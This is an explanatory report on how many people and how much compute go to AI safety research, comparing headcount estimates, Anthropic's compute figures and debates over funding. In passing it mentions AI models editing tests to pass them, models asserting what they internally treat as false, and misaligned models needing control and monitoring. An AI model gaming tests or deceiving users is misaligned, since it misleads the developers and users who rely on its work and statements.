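# Funding AI safety research at scale: how many researchers there are, what more would cost, and what they would change

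## What safety research is and how its scale is measured

AI safety research is meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, whether because someone misuses them or because the systems act against their developers' intentions. Universities, non-profit groups, government institutes and frontier developers all do it. Frontier developers are the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They put far more effort into capability research, which is meant to produce AI systems that can do more, or do it more cheaply.

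Some proposals would shift that balance by having the companies hire many more safety researchers or reserve a larger share of their budgets and chips for safety. Judging these proposals requires some agreement on which work counts as safety research and what unit to measure it in. There is little agreement on either, and the same company can seem to devote a lot or a little to safety depending on the definition and unit used.

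### The main kinds of work

Alignment researchers try to make a model do what its developer intended. For example, if a coding model has learned to pass tests by editing them, they look for a training method that rewards fixing the code instead. The standard tool is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. This is harder when answers are too difficult for people to judge, so researchers also study methods such as debate, in which two copies of a model criticise each other's reasoning in front of a human judge.

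Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model. A model is a very large set of numbers, and a person can learn almost nothing by reading them directly. For example, researchers might find the pattern of internal activity that appears when the model treats a statement as false, then check whether the same pattern appears when the model tells a user that the statement is true.

Evaluation measures what a model can do and what it tends to do, often before release. Researchers might have a model try to break into a practice computer network and record how far it gets. Work on misuse safeguards tries to stop a model from helping people who mean harm. A team might build a filter that catches requests for help with a chemical weapon, then spend weeks trying to trick it and fixing the weaknesses they find.

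*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 into eleven categories. Grouping these categories into the four kinds above, and counting those that don't fit as alignment, gives 40 papers on alignment (31 of them on better human feedback), 19 on interpretability, 12 on safeguards and robustness, and 9 on evaluation. None of the papers were on controlling untrusted AIs, meaning techniques that limit the damage a model can do even if it is misaligned.

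That count is now two years old, and it covers only papers. It can miss control methods in daily use. By August 2026, Anthropic was automatically monitoring every action of about 30,000 AI agents working inside the company, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The study's analysis of incentives will probably stay relevant longer than its count. Delaney and colleagues asked whether each kind of work would help a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful. For three kinds, they found few or no papers and little prospect of stronger incentives: building deliberately misaligned models to study, the safety of many AI systems interacting, and systems that are safe by design. So a company that doubled its safety staff might well do little more work in those three areas.

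### Neighbouring work, and the blurred edge with capability

Three other activities often end up in the same headcount.

- Security keeps outsiders from breaking in and copying a model. It protects the model without changing how the model behaves.
- Content moderation deals with abusive accounts, spam and illegal images on a live product.
- Policy staff write about regulation and talk to governments.

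All of this can affect risk, since a thief who copies a model can strip out its safeguards. But a company could meet a pledge to hire "safety staff" by recruiting moderators, which would produce no new research.

Researchers disagree about what counts as safety research. Delaney and colleagues exclude protection against model theft and "systemic safety", which means making the world around AI systems more resilient, for instance by using AI to defend against AI-enabled cyberattacks. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) includes systemic safety as one of the field's four areas, alongside robustness, monitoring and alignment. Two people using these different lists could therefore get different totals for the same company.

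Safety research is even harder to separate from capability research, because a single project can be both. RLHF began as a safety technique and turned out to make chatbots much more useful to customers. Such a gain in capability from safety research is a spillover, or what Hendrycks and Mazeika call a "capabilities externality." They propose measuring how much any new method improves both a safety score and general performance. A method that raises both has not clearly made a model safer, since a more capable model can also do more damage. In one of their examples, a model can become more truthful by learning more facts, which is ordinary capability progress, or by more accurately reporting its beliefs and its confidence in them, which is closer to pure safety.

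The test is sensible but strict. Much of the work on human feedback, the largest group in the 2024 count, would probably get a mixed verdict. The test can also be applied only after research has produced results, so it is little help to someone who has to classify staff or budgets in advance. In practice, companies classify work by each team's stated purpose, so every figure on safety staff or safety spending is only as reliable as those statements.

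### Three uses for the same chips

Compute is the computing power, mostly on specialised chips, that developers use to train, study and run models. A frontier developer can put it to three uses: serving customers, capability research and safety research. Serving customers means running finished models to answer questions or write code, which the trade calls inference. Capability research trains stronger models and tries out better methods of building them. The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, writes the constraint as

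$$x + s + i = 1,$$

where $x$ is the share of compute in capability research, $s$ the share in safety research and $i$ the share that serves customers. Every point added to $s$ has to come out of $x$ or $i$. Gan's starting case is 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers, a set of assumed round numbers.

The constraint matters because chips are scarce. In its IPO filing, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and reports more customer demand than it can serve, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Chips used for safety experiments could therefore have been earning revenue from customers instead.

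The amount of compute a company gives to safety research can also grow while its share of the total falls. If a company's compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a constant 5 percent share gives its safety researchers twice the computing power after half a year. If the share fell to 4 percent over that time, the company could still truthfully report that safety compute had grown by 60 percent.

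Safety research needs many chips because its experiments often require training and running models repeatedly. For example, to find out whether a new training method stops a model from editing its own tests, a researcher has to train one copy of the model with the method and one without, run both on thousands of tasks, grade the results (often with another model), and repeat the whole experiment to rule out luck. Each step occupies chips for hours or days. A small model would need fewer chips, but a method that works on a small model may fail on the large one that the company will release. A researcher without chips has to wait for access before running the experiment.

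Some safety research does not need the largest models. Delaney and colleagues note that this is true of developing better interpretability techniques, which is one reason the subject suits universities. Gan assumes that half of a developer's safety learning needs no dedicated compute, for example what it learns from studying models already in use, and that the other half grows with the square root of the compute. On those assumptions, doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent raises the rate of learning by only about a fifth. Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), similarly assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of capability research at a given level of capability. Gan chose these curves to make the model run, not from measurements, but their general shape, in which each added unit of compute yields less than the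 one before, seems a reasonable guess.

### People, money and compute

Three natural measures of the scale of safety research are people, money and compute. People are preferably counted as full-time equivalents (FTEs), so that two half-time researchers count as one. Money includes spending on pay, chips, data and grants to outsiders. Each measure gives a safety share, the fraction of some total that goes to safety, which means little unless the total is specified.

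Larkfield, an invented company, illustrates how much this matters. It has 2,000 employees, of whom 800 do research, and 120 of those are safety researchers. Another 280 people work on security, content moderation and policy. Every employee costs $500,000 a year, so staff cost $1 billion. Compute costs $4 billion: $1.6 billion to serve customers, $2.3 billion for capability research and $100 million for safety research.

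| What is counted | Safety | Total | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, security, moderation and policy staff, among all staff | 400 | 2,000 | 20% |
| Safety researchers, among research staff | 120 | 800 | 15% |
| Safety researchers, among all staff | 120 | 2,000 | 6% |
| Safety pay and compute, in research spending | $160 million | $2.8 billion | 5.7% |
| Safety compute, in research compute | $100 million | $2.4 billion | 4.2% |
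| Safety pay and compute, in all spending | $160 million | $5 billion | 3.2% |
| Safety compute, in all compute | $100 million | $4 billion | 2.5% |

Larkfield's press office can say 20 percent and its critics can say 2.5 percent, and nobody has lied.

If Larkfield doubled its safety researchers to 240 and bought no more chips, safety's share of research staff would rise from 15 to 26 percent, but its share of research compute would stay at 4.2 percent. The compute behind each safety researcher would fall from about $830,000 a year to about $420,000, compared with $3.4 million for each capability researcher. How much the new researchers got done would then depend on how much of their work needed large experiments. Hendrycks and Mazeika list headcount, compute and data budgets together as the resources of a safety team, which seems right because a promise about one of them is little evidence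 about the others.

Real figures have the same problem with totals, and their labels also vary. Anthropic used about 6 percent of its research compute for safety work in one sample week of July 2026, and about 12 percent of the compute in the part of its research that AI drives, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reported these figures as 6 to 12 percent of the company's computing resources going to "safety monitoring". That wording sounds like a share of all the company's compute, not just research compute, and it narrows safety work to watching what models do.

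Outsiders cannot easily check how much compute a company spends on safety research. Gan points out that cloud providers can see whether a job is training a model or serving customers, but telling safety research from capability research is harder. Anthropic's figure is based on best-effort labels, and according to its listing documents, the company plans compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

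Publications are easier to count, and some people have tried using them as a stand-in. The web page *safety blogs* used a language model to sort 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers by title. A commenter on the LessWrong post *how much of ai labs research is safety* pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate site, which the count seemed to have missed. Counting papers also gives a short note the same weight as a year's work by twenty people.

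### Two questions and three positions

Whether companies should spend much more on safety research is a separate question from how much more staff would change. Someone might think the danger justifies ten times the spending and still expect little from hiring more researchers, because the money would do more if spent on chips or outside the companies.

Those who want far more spending think the present effort is far too small for the danger. In a 2024 article in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. At Larkfield, that would mean about $930 million a year instead of $160 million.

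Others accept the danger but argue that the field runs short of chips or good problems to work on before it runs short of people, and that AI systems can increasingly do the research themselves. They can point to an Anthropic demonstration from April 2026, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Nine AI agents worked on one safety problem for a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute, and closed 97 percent of the performance gap that the task set them. Two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week. This was a single task, chosen and reported by the company that sells the agents, and it had a clear score, which much safety research lacks.

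The third position is that research inside companies cannot be trusted to lower the risk, because the firm that pays for it also profits from releasing the next model. Hendrycks and Mazeika record a version of this worry, that safety work creates a false sense of safety and so leads to earlier releases. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's listing documents as playing down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. The same documents, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), tell investors that Anthropic tries to mitigate catastrophic risks but that "there can be no assurance that our efforts will be successful". Prospectuses routinely include such disclaimers, but this one is also accurate, since nobody knows whether those efforts will succeed.

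## How many safety researchers there are

No official body counts AI safety researchers, and the largest companies declined to give a journalist their numbers in March 2026. The best public estimate is that about 600 full-time-equivalent researchers worldwide worked on technical safety in September 2025, and the true number is probably higher. A separate count in March 2026, which used a much looser definition, found 373 safety staff at four leading companies. If one company hired 500 more safety researchers from outside the field, the worldwide estimate would rise by over 80 percent.

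### McAleese's worldwide count

The worldwide estimate comes from Stephen McAleese, who first counted the field in 2022 and updated the count in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). He listed organisations he found through web searches and Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that runs many searches and writes up what it finds. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, gave him more data. McAleese then visited the organisations' websites.

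For each organisation, he looked at the staff page, LinkedIn and its published research, then made what he calls "an intuitive guess" at the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs). Most staff at large companies do other work, so for those he read the published research agendas and papers and tried to count only teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability.

The guesses add up to 604 technical FTEs at 67 active organisations, but they are rough. For example, a reader noticed that McAleese had listed Apart Research, a research non-profit, twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. The corrected table has a single row of 30.

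McAleese made a second list for non-technical work, meaning policy, governance and advocacy, and counted about 500 FTEs at 49 organisations. The European AI Office has 50 of these FTEs and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, has 40. These people may well lower the risk from AI, but few of them do safety research as section 1 defined it, so the 600 technical FTEs are the number to compare with a company's promise to hire researchers. Some articles quote the combined total of 1,100. In 2022 he had estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs.

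Most of the technical researchers in his table work outside the companies that build the strongest models. He lists 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. These 90 are 15 percent of the total. The largest entry is the UK government's AI Security Institute, with 50. University groups have about 130. Much of the remainder is at non-profits such as METR (31), which measures what AI systems can do, and at start-ups such as Goodfire (29), which works on interpretability.

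The table is less useful for showing what these people work on, because McAleese puts each organisation in one category. All 40 of Anthropic's researchers are counted under interpretability, although many of them surely do something else. Only two organisations, with 11 FTEs between them, are listed under controlling untrusted AIs. That fits the lack of company papers on control in the 2024 survey by Delaney and colleagues, but neither source would show people doing control work inside a larger organisation.

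### How fast the field is growing

McAleese fitted a curve to the number of technical FTEs from 2010 to 2025 and found that exponential growth of 21 percent a year matched it best. Written out, that is

$$N(t) = N_0 \times 1.21^{t},$$

where $N_0$ is the number of FTEs at the start and $t$ is the number of years since then. The time the field takes to double is the $t$ at which $1.21^{t} = 2$:

$$t = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln 1.21} \approx 3.6 \text{ years}.$$

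Drawing such a curve requires a headcount for every year, but McAleese had guesses only for 2025, so he assumed that each organisation had its 2025 headcount from the year it started. Google DeepMind therefore appears in the data with 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. Two older institutes with ten each bring the 2010 total to 50, and the total hardly changes over the next five years.

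One reader who remembered the field in 2015 thought at most 30 people were then working on what he would have called existential risk from AI. McAleese agreed that his own figure for that year, about 50, was too high. Starting the curve too high flattens it, so the early data probably lowers the estimated growth rate.

McAleese's count rose from 300 FTEs in 2022 to 600 in 2025, or 26 percent a year, but some of that rise comes from him finding more organisations. Adding up the staff numbers in his 2025 table for only the organisations that existed in 2022 gives 386 FTEs for 2022 instead of 300. Growth from 386 to 604 is 16 percent a year, which is probably too low, since many of those organisations must have been smaller in 2022.

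Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports roughly 100 full-time researchers when OpenAI introduced GPT-1 in 2018, and six times as many by 2025. The later figure is so close to McAleese's that it probably comes from him, and therefore does little to confirm his count.

| Comparison | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| McAleese's fitted curve, 2010 to 2025 | 21% | 3.6 years |
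| A reader's guess of 30 people in 2015, to 604 in 2025 | 35% | 2.3 years |
| About 100 people in 2018, to 600 in 2025 | 29% | 2.7 years |
| McAleese's 2022 estimate of 300, to 600 in 2025 | 26% | 3.0 years |
| Organisations in the 2025 table only, 386 in 2022 to 604 in 2025 | 16% | 4.6 years |

The field seems to be growing by 20 to 30 percent a year. At 25 percent, 604 FTEs in September 2025 would have become about 750 by September 2026. McAleese's earlier model is a reason for some caution about projecting further. In 2022 it put growth at 28 percent a year, faster than his new curve, but predicted only 484 FTEs for 2025 because it started from a shorter list.

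The growth figures for non-technical work are harder to believe. McAleese reports about 30 percent a year from a straight-line fit, but a straight line adds the same number of people each year, so its percentage growth falls over time. Growing from 100 people to 500 in three years would take 71 percent a year. The broader coverage of the 2025 count probably explains much of the difference.

### Whom the count leaves out

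The most serious objection came from a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. He argued that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations rather than everyone who works on AI safety. Many academics study the same problems without using the label or belonging to a group that does. The counts for listed groups could also be far off. McAleese had given CHAI 10 FTEs, while the researcher estimated about 18.

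McAleese accepted the main point, that his table would miss someone who calls herself a language model researcher and splits her time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods. He said he might add an "other" category for such people. When another reader was surprised by the low numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, he conceded that large companies could have many staff who work on safety part of the time. Another commenter thought that Google DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40 people, compared with the 30 in the table.

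The CHAI researcher also said that Chinese institutes were missing, including some that describe their work as AI safety. McAleese's technical table has one Chinese entry, a group at Peking University with 10 FTEs, which is under 2 percent of the total. Publication records suggest a much larger Chinese effort. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project that tracks research, found 6,772 AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at a Chinese organisation, or 12 percent of the world's total. American organisations had 11,829, or 21 percent. Over those years, Chinese output grew by 365 percent and American output by 66 percent.

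These article counts can't be converted into a number of people. They imply about 56,000 articles worldwide in six years, and 604 researchers would have had to write about 15 each every year to reach that total. So the Observatory must be using a far broader definition of safety or counting many people who work on it only occasionally, and probably both. The counts do support the narrower claim that a list with one Chinese group on it leaves out many people in China.

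One commenter noticed that McAleese's new figures for past years were consistently higher than his old ones. In 2022 he estimated that there had been fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, and in 2025 he raised that to more than 100. If he keeps discovering people who had been in the field for years, he is presumably missing such people now, and the commenter suggested that the true present total might be 50 to 100 percent higher than his estimate, or 900 to 1,200. McAleese replied that some of the revision came from listing more organisations, which supports the commenter's argument, and some from a change in his model. In 2022 he had assumed that each organisation started with one FTE and grew steadily to its present size, which gives lower numbers for early years, so 50 to 100 percent probably overstates the undercount.

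McAleese's estimate also includes some overcounting, mainly on the non-technical side. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge said the centre covers a broad range of ethics and humanities topics, and that perhaps a quarter of the 25 FTEs McAleese gave it worked on the risks he had in mind. McAleese said he had guessed a fraction for each such organisation and might have guessed too high.

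The technical figure is more likely to be too low than too high. A range of 600 to 1,200 for September 2025 covers most of the disagreement, if "safety researcher" means someone who does this work as their main job. If the term includes everyone who has written a paper on robustness, the number could be many times larger.

Some commenters asked whether that is a lot of people for the job. One compared the field with the Human Genome Project, which had about 3,000 researchers, the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, which had about 2,000, and the Apollo programme, which had about 400,000 people. He got these figures from ChatGPT, so they are only rough indications. He concluded that a few thousand focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. Another commenter replied that having too few would be a much worse mistake than having too many. The comparison is limited because a vaccine team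 can run a trial to find out whether it has succeeded, but nobody has an equivalent trial for the safety of future AI systems. Still, on any of the figures above, the field is smaller than the vaccine and genome projects were.

### Olson's count at four companies

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson counted safety staff only at AI companies. She found that 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI worked full time on making AI safe and trustworthy. The companies declined to give her their staff numbers, so the count comes from Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which used software to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources for people in safety-related work. The full column is available in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety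 as much as they claim to?*

Dividing one by the other gives at most 3.4 percent. Olson does not state this percentage herself; it appears in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of her column. The summary also wrongly claims that she did not disclose how the count was made. The method matters a good deal for interpreting the number.

Glass.ai counted generously. It included people who keep systems secure and people who try to stop chatbots from sending users into psychosis, along with those who work on alignment. It looked at people with general titles such as "member of technical staff", which many AI companies give to almost all their engineers and researchers. It also included safety fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, who are usually outsiders that a company pays for reporting flaws. It's hard to see how bug bounty participants could be working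 full time on safety at that company.

But software can find only what people have made public, so it may have missed researchers whose LinkedIn pages say only "research scientist." Olson acknowledges that the analysis probably misses relevant staff at each firm.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said that the estimates were too low, but none of them offered a better one. Anthropic said that the figure of 119 people attributed to it "materially understates" how many of its staff have day jobs reducing risks from advanced AI. xAI did not reply. The companies may be right, but they have the payroll data to settle the matter quickly. Until they do, it seems reasonable to give their objections only a little weight.

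The total of 11,000 employees also needs checking, because these companies grow quickly. *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), an anonymous blog post on Intelligibberish, puts OpenAI at about 4,500 employees and Anthropic at about 1,500 in March 2026. Adding the roughly 4,000 that Olson mentions for DeepMind leaves about 1,000 for xAI, so the figures are consistent with the total.

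The figure of 1,500 employees for Anthropic looks too low, however. The company grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to its registration statement, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). If it grew at a steady rate, it would have had about 3,100 employees when Olson's column came out. The 119 safety staff would then be about 4 percent of the company instead of 8 percent, and the safety share across all four companies would drop from 3.4 to about 3 percent.

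### Why the two counts differ so much

Anthropic is the only company for which both counts give a firm number, and Olson's is three times McAleese's. Olson's column gives no separate number for OpenAI. The figure of about 200 that people often attribute to her, and compare with McAleese's 15 FTEs, comes from Mentat, which credits both this figure and its count of two or three people at xAI to unnamed others. Subtracting Anthropic's 119 from Olson's total of 373 leaves 254 for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI together. That is consistent with 200 at OpenAI and about 50 at Google DeepMind, but it doesn't confirm the OpenAI figure.

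| Company | McAleese, technical FTEs, September 2025 | Olson, safety staff, March 2026 | What the company told Olson | All employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 | No separate figure (about 200 according to Mentat, unconfirmed) | Estimate too low; its teams are large and growing | About 4,500 in March 2026 (Intelligibberish) |
| Google DeepMind | 30 (a commenter says over 40) | No separate figure | Estimate too low; it has "an extensive team" | About 4,000 |
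| Anthropic | 40 | 119 | Estimate too low; safety is part of all key teams | 5,300 in September 2026 (IBTimes UK) |
| xAI | Not listed | No separate figure (two or three according to Mentat, unconfirmed) | No reply | No figure |
| Meta | 5 | Not counted | Not asked | No figure |
| The four companies in Olson's count | 85 | 373 | | More than 11,000 in March 2026 |

If the gap at OpenAI is real, most of it must come from differences in who was counted. For example, an engineer there who maintains the filter that blocks requests for help with weapons publishes nothing, and her team exists to keep a product running. McAleese worked from research agendas and papers, and so would have had no reason to include her. Glass.ai's software would have counted her if her profile mentioned safety. The same holds for security staff and for people who study how ChatGPT affects users in distress. At Larkfield,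 the invented company of section 1, including security, moderation and policy staff raised the number from 120 to 400, so a threefold difference from definitions alone would not be surprising.

Staff growth between the two counts also explains some of the difference. The counts were six months apart, and at Anthropic's average growth rate the whole company would have grown by about 64 percent in that time. If its safety staff grew at the same rate, McAleese's 40 would have become 66 by March 2026, and a looser definition would have to account for the remaining increase to 119. Hiring alone could not plausibly have taken OpenAI from 15 to 200 in six months.

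McAleese's figure of 15 for OpenAI looks low even by its own criteria, because it is based on published research, which favours companies that publish a lot and name their teams. A fair guess is that the number of people at OpenAI whose main job was technical safety research was between the two figures, and nearer to the middle than to either end. That number has since changed with resignations and the October 2026 firing of three safety researchers, which thezvi describes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*.

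McAleese's definition is the closer match for a proposal that a company double its safety research, although his numbers for companies are probably too small. Olson's count is better for estimating what share of a company's workforce has any job connected with safety. That share is about 3 percent, which is strikingly low given how generously Glass.ai counted. Replacing the 85 in McAleese's table with Olson's 373 would raise the worldwide total to about 890, just short of the 900 to 1,200 that the commenter's correction implies, though it would mix two definitions.

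### How many people work on capabilities

Nobody has a good estimate of the number of capability researchers, even though advocates of more safety hiring often compare safety researchers with them, using ratios such as 1 to 30.

The usual method of counting everyone outside safety as working on capabilities overstates the number of capabilities staff. For the four companies in Olson's count, it would give about 10,600 people, or 28 for each member of the safety staff, but that total includes lawyers, recruiters, accountants and a fast-growing number of salespeople. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, found that sales and related roles rose within a year from 17 to 31 percent of Anthropic's advertised jobs, and from 18 to 28 percent of OpenAI's. Many people in these roles help business customers use existing models, which doesn't make the next model stronger.

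*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a better method, in which companies would report the number and seniority of their AI researchers by team, excluding staff who build products or features on top of existing AI systems. Outsiders could then compare the team that trains new models with the team that studies their safety. But the companies would have to supply these figures, and they have not been willing to give even their total number of safety researchers.

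The ratio of capability researchers to safety researchers depends almost entirely on assumptions. If a fifth of the 11,000 employees do capability research, that is 2,200 people, or about 6 for each of Olson's 373 safety staff. If half do, it is 5,500 people, or about 15 for each. With McAleese's stricter count of 85 safety researchers, the same two assumptions give ratios of about 26 to 1 and 65 to 1. In all four cases, capability researchers far outnumber safety researchers.

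The growth rates are a little more informative. A commenter compared McAleese's chart with one for the whole field and estimated that the number of capability researchers was growing by 30 to 40 percent a year, against 21 percent for technical safety researchers. If both rates held, the number of capability researchers per safety researcher would double in five to ten years. But the first rate is one person's judgement from a chart and the second is also uncertain, so the gap between them could be smaller or might not exist.

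Total employment at the leading companies has grown much faster than either rate, so a company can hire safety staff quickly and still see their share of its workforce fall. In 2023 Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 employees and OpenAI from 375 to 770, according to The Information. By September 2026 Anthropic had 5,300 employees, more than sixty times as many as at the start of 2023. Intelligibberish reports that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to 8,000 during 2026, mostly by hiring in product development, engineering, research and sales. If 3.4 percent of OpenAI's staff work on safety, which is the four-company average, about 120 of those 3,500 new employees would have to work on safety to keep that share from falling.

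Headcounts may also become a less useful measure of both safety and capability research as AI systems take over more of the work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests watching for two signs of this. The number of researchers might fall because a few people with AI help can do what a large team used to do, or the gap in output might widen between researchers who use the tools well and those who don't. A company with 50 capability researchers and many AI agents could then be doing more than one with 500 researchers and no agents. The ratio of capability to safety researchers would understate capability research's lead, unless safety researchers got the same help.

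### Companies that call all their work safety

Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded in 2024, is hard to classify in a count of safety researchers. The company says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning a safe AI system that surpasses people across a broad range of tasks. It intends to advance capabilities while keeping safety ahead of them (Singh, 2026, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*). Investors have put $8 billion into it. A count could include all of its researchers because the company's stated purpose is safety, or none of them because it is trying to build superintelligence.

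McAleese left it out of his tables but included Conjecture, a start-up with 10 FTEs that has investigated its own AI architecture, intended to keep a system's capabilities within bounds and its reasoning understandable to people. There is a case for treating the two differently, since Conjecture's design includes limits on capability, but the count still depends heavily on the judgement of whoever makes the list.

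If a company that presents safety as central to its aims had 100 researchers, counting all of them would add a sixth to McAleese's technical total. Counting all the researchers at three companies of that size could make the field appear to have grown by half, even if no one's work had changed. Singh, citing The Economist, reports that 29 new research companies raised a combined $23 billion over two years, and that some of them also present safety as central to their aims.

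Hendrycks and Mazeika propose a test for research results. A rougher test for sorting staff is whether their team would continue the same work if the company stopped caring about safety. A team that trains larger models would, so its members are capability researchers, however the company describes itself. A team looking for signs of deception inside those models probably would not. Some people would still be hard to place, such as those who make a model follow instructions more reliably, since customers pay for that too. They could be listed separately.

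The same difficulty arises at larger companies. Anthropic told Olson that safety was part of all its key teams and "not siloed into one function", a milder version of Safe Superintelligence's claim. That may accurately describe how people there work, but if a company can count anyone whose job has something to do with safety, it can keep a promise to double its safety staff by changing job descriptions. For outsiders to check such a promise, the company would have to name the teams it covers, say how many FTEs each had at the start, and exclude people reassigned to those teams without a change in their work.

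## What share of compute and money goes to safety

The most direct public figure is Anthropic's estimate that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety in one week of July 2026. Combined with the company's accounts, this suggests that safety took about 3 to 4.5 percent of all Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026, at a cost of roughly $270 million to $400 million. No comparable figure seems to be public for OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so estimates for the whole industry rely heavily on Anthropic's figure for a single week.

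### Anthropic's 6 percent

The estimate comes from Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic proposed that frontier developers report how much of their AI research is done by AI systems, how well people oversee the AI agents working inside each company, and how each company divides its compute. It gave its own numbers as a snapshot and said it would expect them to shift if developers agreed to slow down together.

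To produce a figure like this, someone has to label every job on the research chips by purpose and add up the chip time for each label. Anthropic used what Gan calls best-effort labels. A training run for the next large model is clearly capability research, and a search for signs of deception inside an existing model is clearly safety research. But a run that trains a model both to follow instructions closely and to refuse requests for help with weapons could get either label. If such mixed jobs used another 10 percent of research compute, Anthropic could honestly report 6 percent or 16 percent, depending on a labeling rule that outsiders haven't seen.

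The choice of week could also matter a lot. Suppose that research uses 100 units of compute in a normal week, of which safety gets 6 and one large training run gets 40. If the run finishes and its chips are used to serve customers the following week, safety's share of research compute rises from 6 to 10 percent, even though the safety teams' work hasn't changed. The share would also jump in a week when those teams were testing a new model before release. An average over a year would be much more informative.

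Anthropic may eventually provide one. It plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access to internal data comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have, and to let them monitor measures of this kind. They could check a sample of the labels and measure how much of the compute is hard to classify.

The company's other safety figure is 12 percent of the compute used in the part of its research that AI drives. Since that compute is included in the 6 percent of all research compute that went to safety, AI-driven research can have used no more than half of all research compute that week. Safety's share of compute in the remaining research was therefore below 6 percent. Safety experiments may be easier to hand over to AI agents, or the agents themselves may need a lot of monitoring, and the two percentages are consistent with either explanation.

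A share of compute also leaves out some of what a company gives up for safety. Gan reports that Anthropic, in its registration statement, says it has delayed releases and limited the first availability of models so that safety measures could keep pace. A month's delay to a popular model might cost more than a month of safety experiments, but it uses no chips, so it adds nothing to the 6 percent. The share also leaves out researchers' pay, though that is probably small by comparison. Even at $1 million a person, the 119 safety staff in Olson's count would cost $119 million a year.

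### From research compute to all compute

Research is only one use of Anthropic's chips, so safety's share of the company's total compute must be lower than 6 percent. How much lower depends on the size of the research budget. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October before a planned sale of shares, allows a rough estimate.

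Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Gan calculates from the financial statements that at most 27 percent of compute spending went to serving paying customers, down from at most 38 percent in 2025. The remaining 73 percent or more, at least $6.5 billion, paid for research, model development, the company's internal use of its models, and free users. The filing does not list safety spending separately. Anthropic runs its chips as one pool, so it probably had to classify its compute use specially to produce the 6 percent figure.

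If research takes a share $r$ of all compute, safety's share of all compute is

$$0.06 \times r.$$

The accounts don't give $r$, because they combine research with free users and internal use. If $r$ is between half and three quarters, which seems reasonable, safety gets 3 to 4.5 percent of all compute, or about $270 million to $400 million in those six months. This estimate treats one July week as typical of the previous half-year and assumes that an hour of chip time costs the same for safety researchers as for everyone else. The true figure could easily be outside this range, but only a large error in the labels would change it by a factor of ten.

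These percentages are lower than those used in some of the modelling. In the starting case Gan uses (section 1), research gets 55 percent of all compute, and safety gets 5 of those 55 points, or about 9 percent of research compute. At Anthropic's percentage, safety would get 3.3 of the 55 points. Anyone using the starting case to describe the present should probably cut its safety share by about a third.

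Spending is rising so fast that dollar amounts soon go out of date. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, four times the $1.39 billion of a year earlier, according to Gan. At that rate, the same calculation puts safety compute at about $670 million to $1 billion a year. If safety had the same share in 2025, spending on safety compute quadrupled in twelve months, while the number of technical safety researchers worldwide was growing by perhaps 20 to 30 percent a year. We can't tell whether the share held steady, because there is no earlier estimate.

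Dividing $670 million to $1 billion by Olson's count of 119 safety staff gives about $5.6 million to $8.4 million of compute per person a year. The count is from March and Anthropic was hiring quickly, but even with twice as many safety staff, each would have at least $2.8 million, well above the $830,000 at Larkfield, the invented company in section 1. On this evidence, Anthropic could double its safety staff and still give each of them a lot of compute.

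However, some safety jobs have to run regardless of how many researchers there are, such as tests of each new model and automatic monitoring of the company's agents. If those jobs use most of the safety compute, a newly hired researcher could still wait weeks for chips to run her own experiment. To show whether they do, Anthropic would have to break down its safety compute into routine checks and new research.

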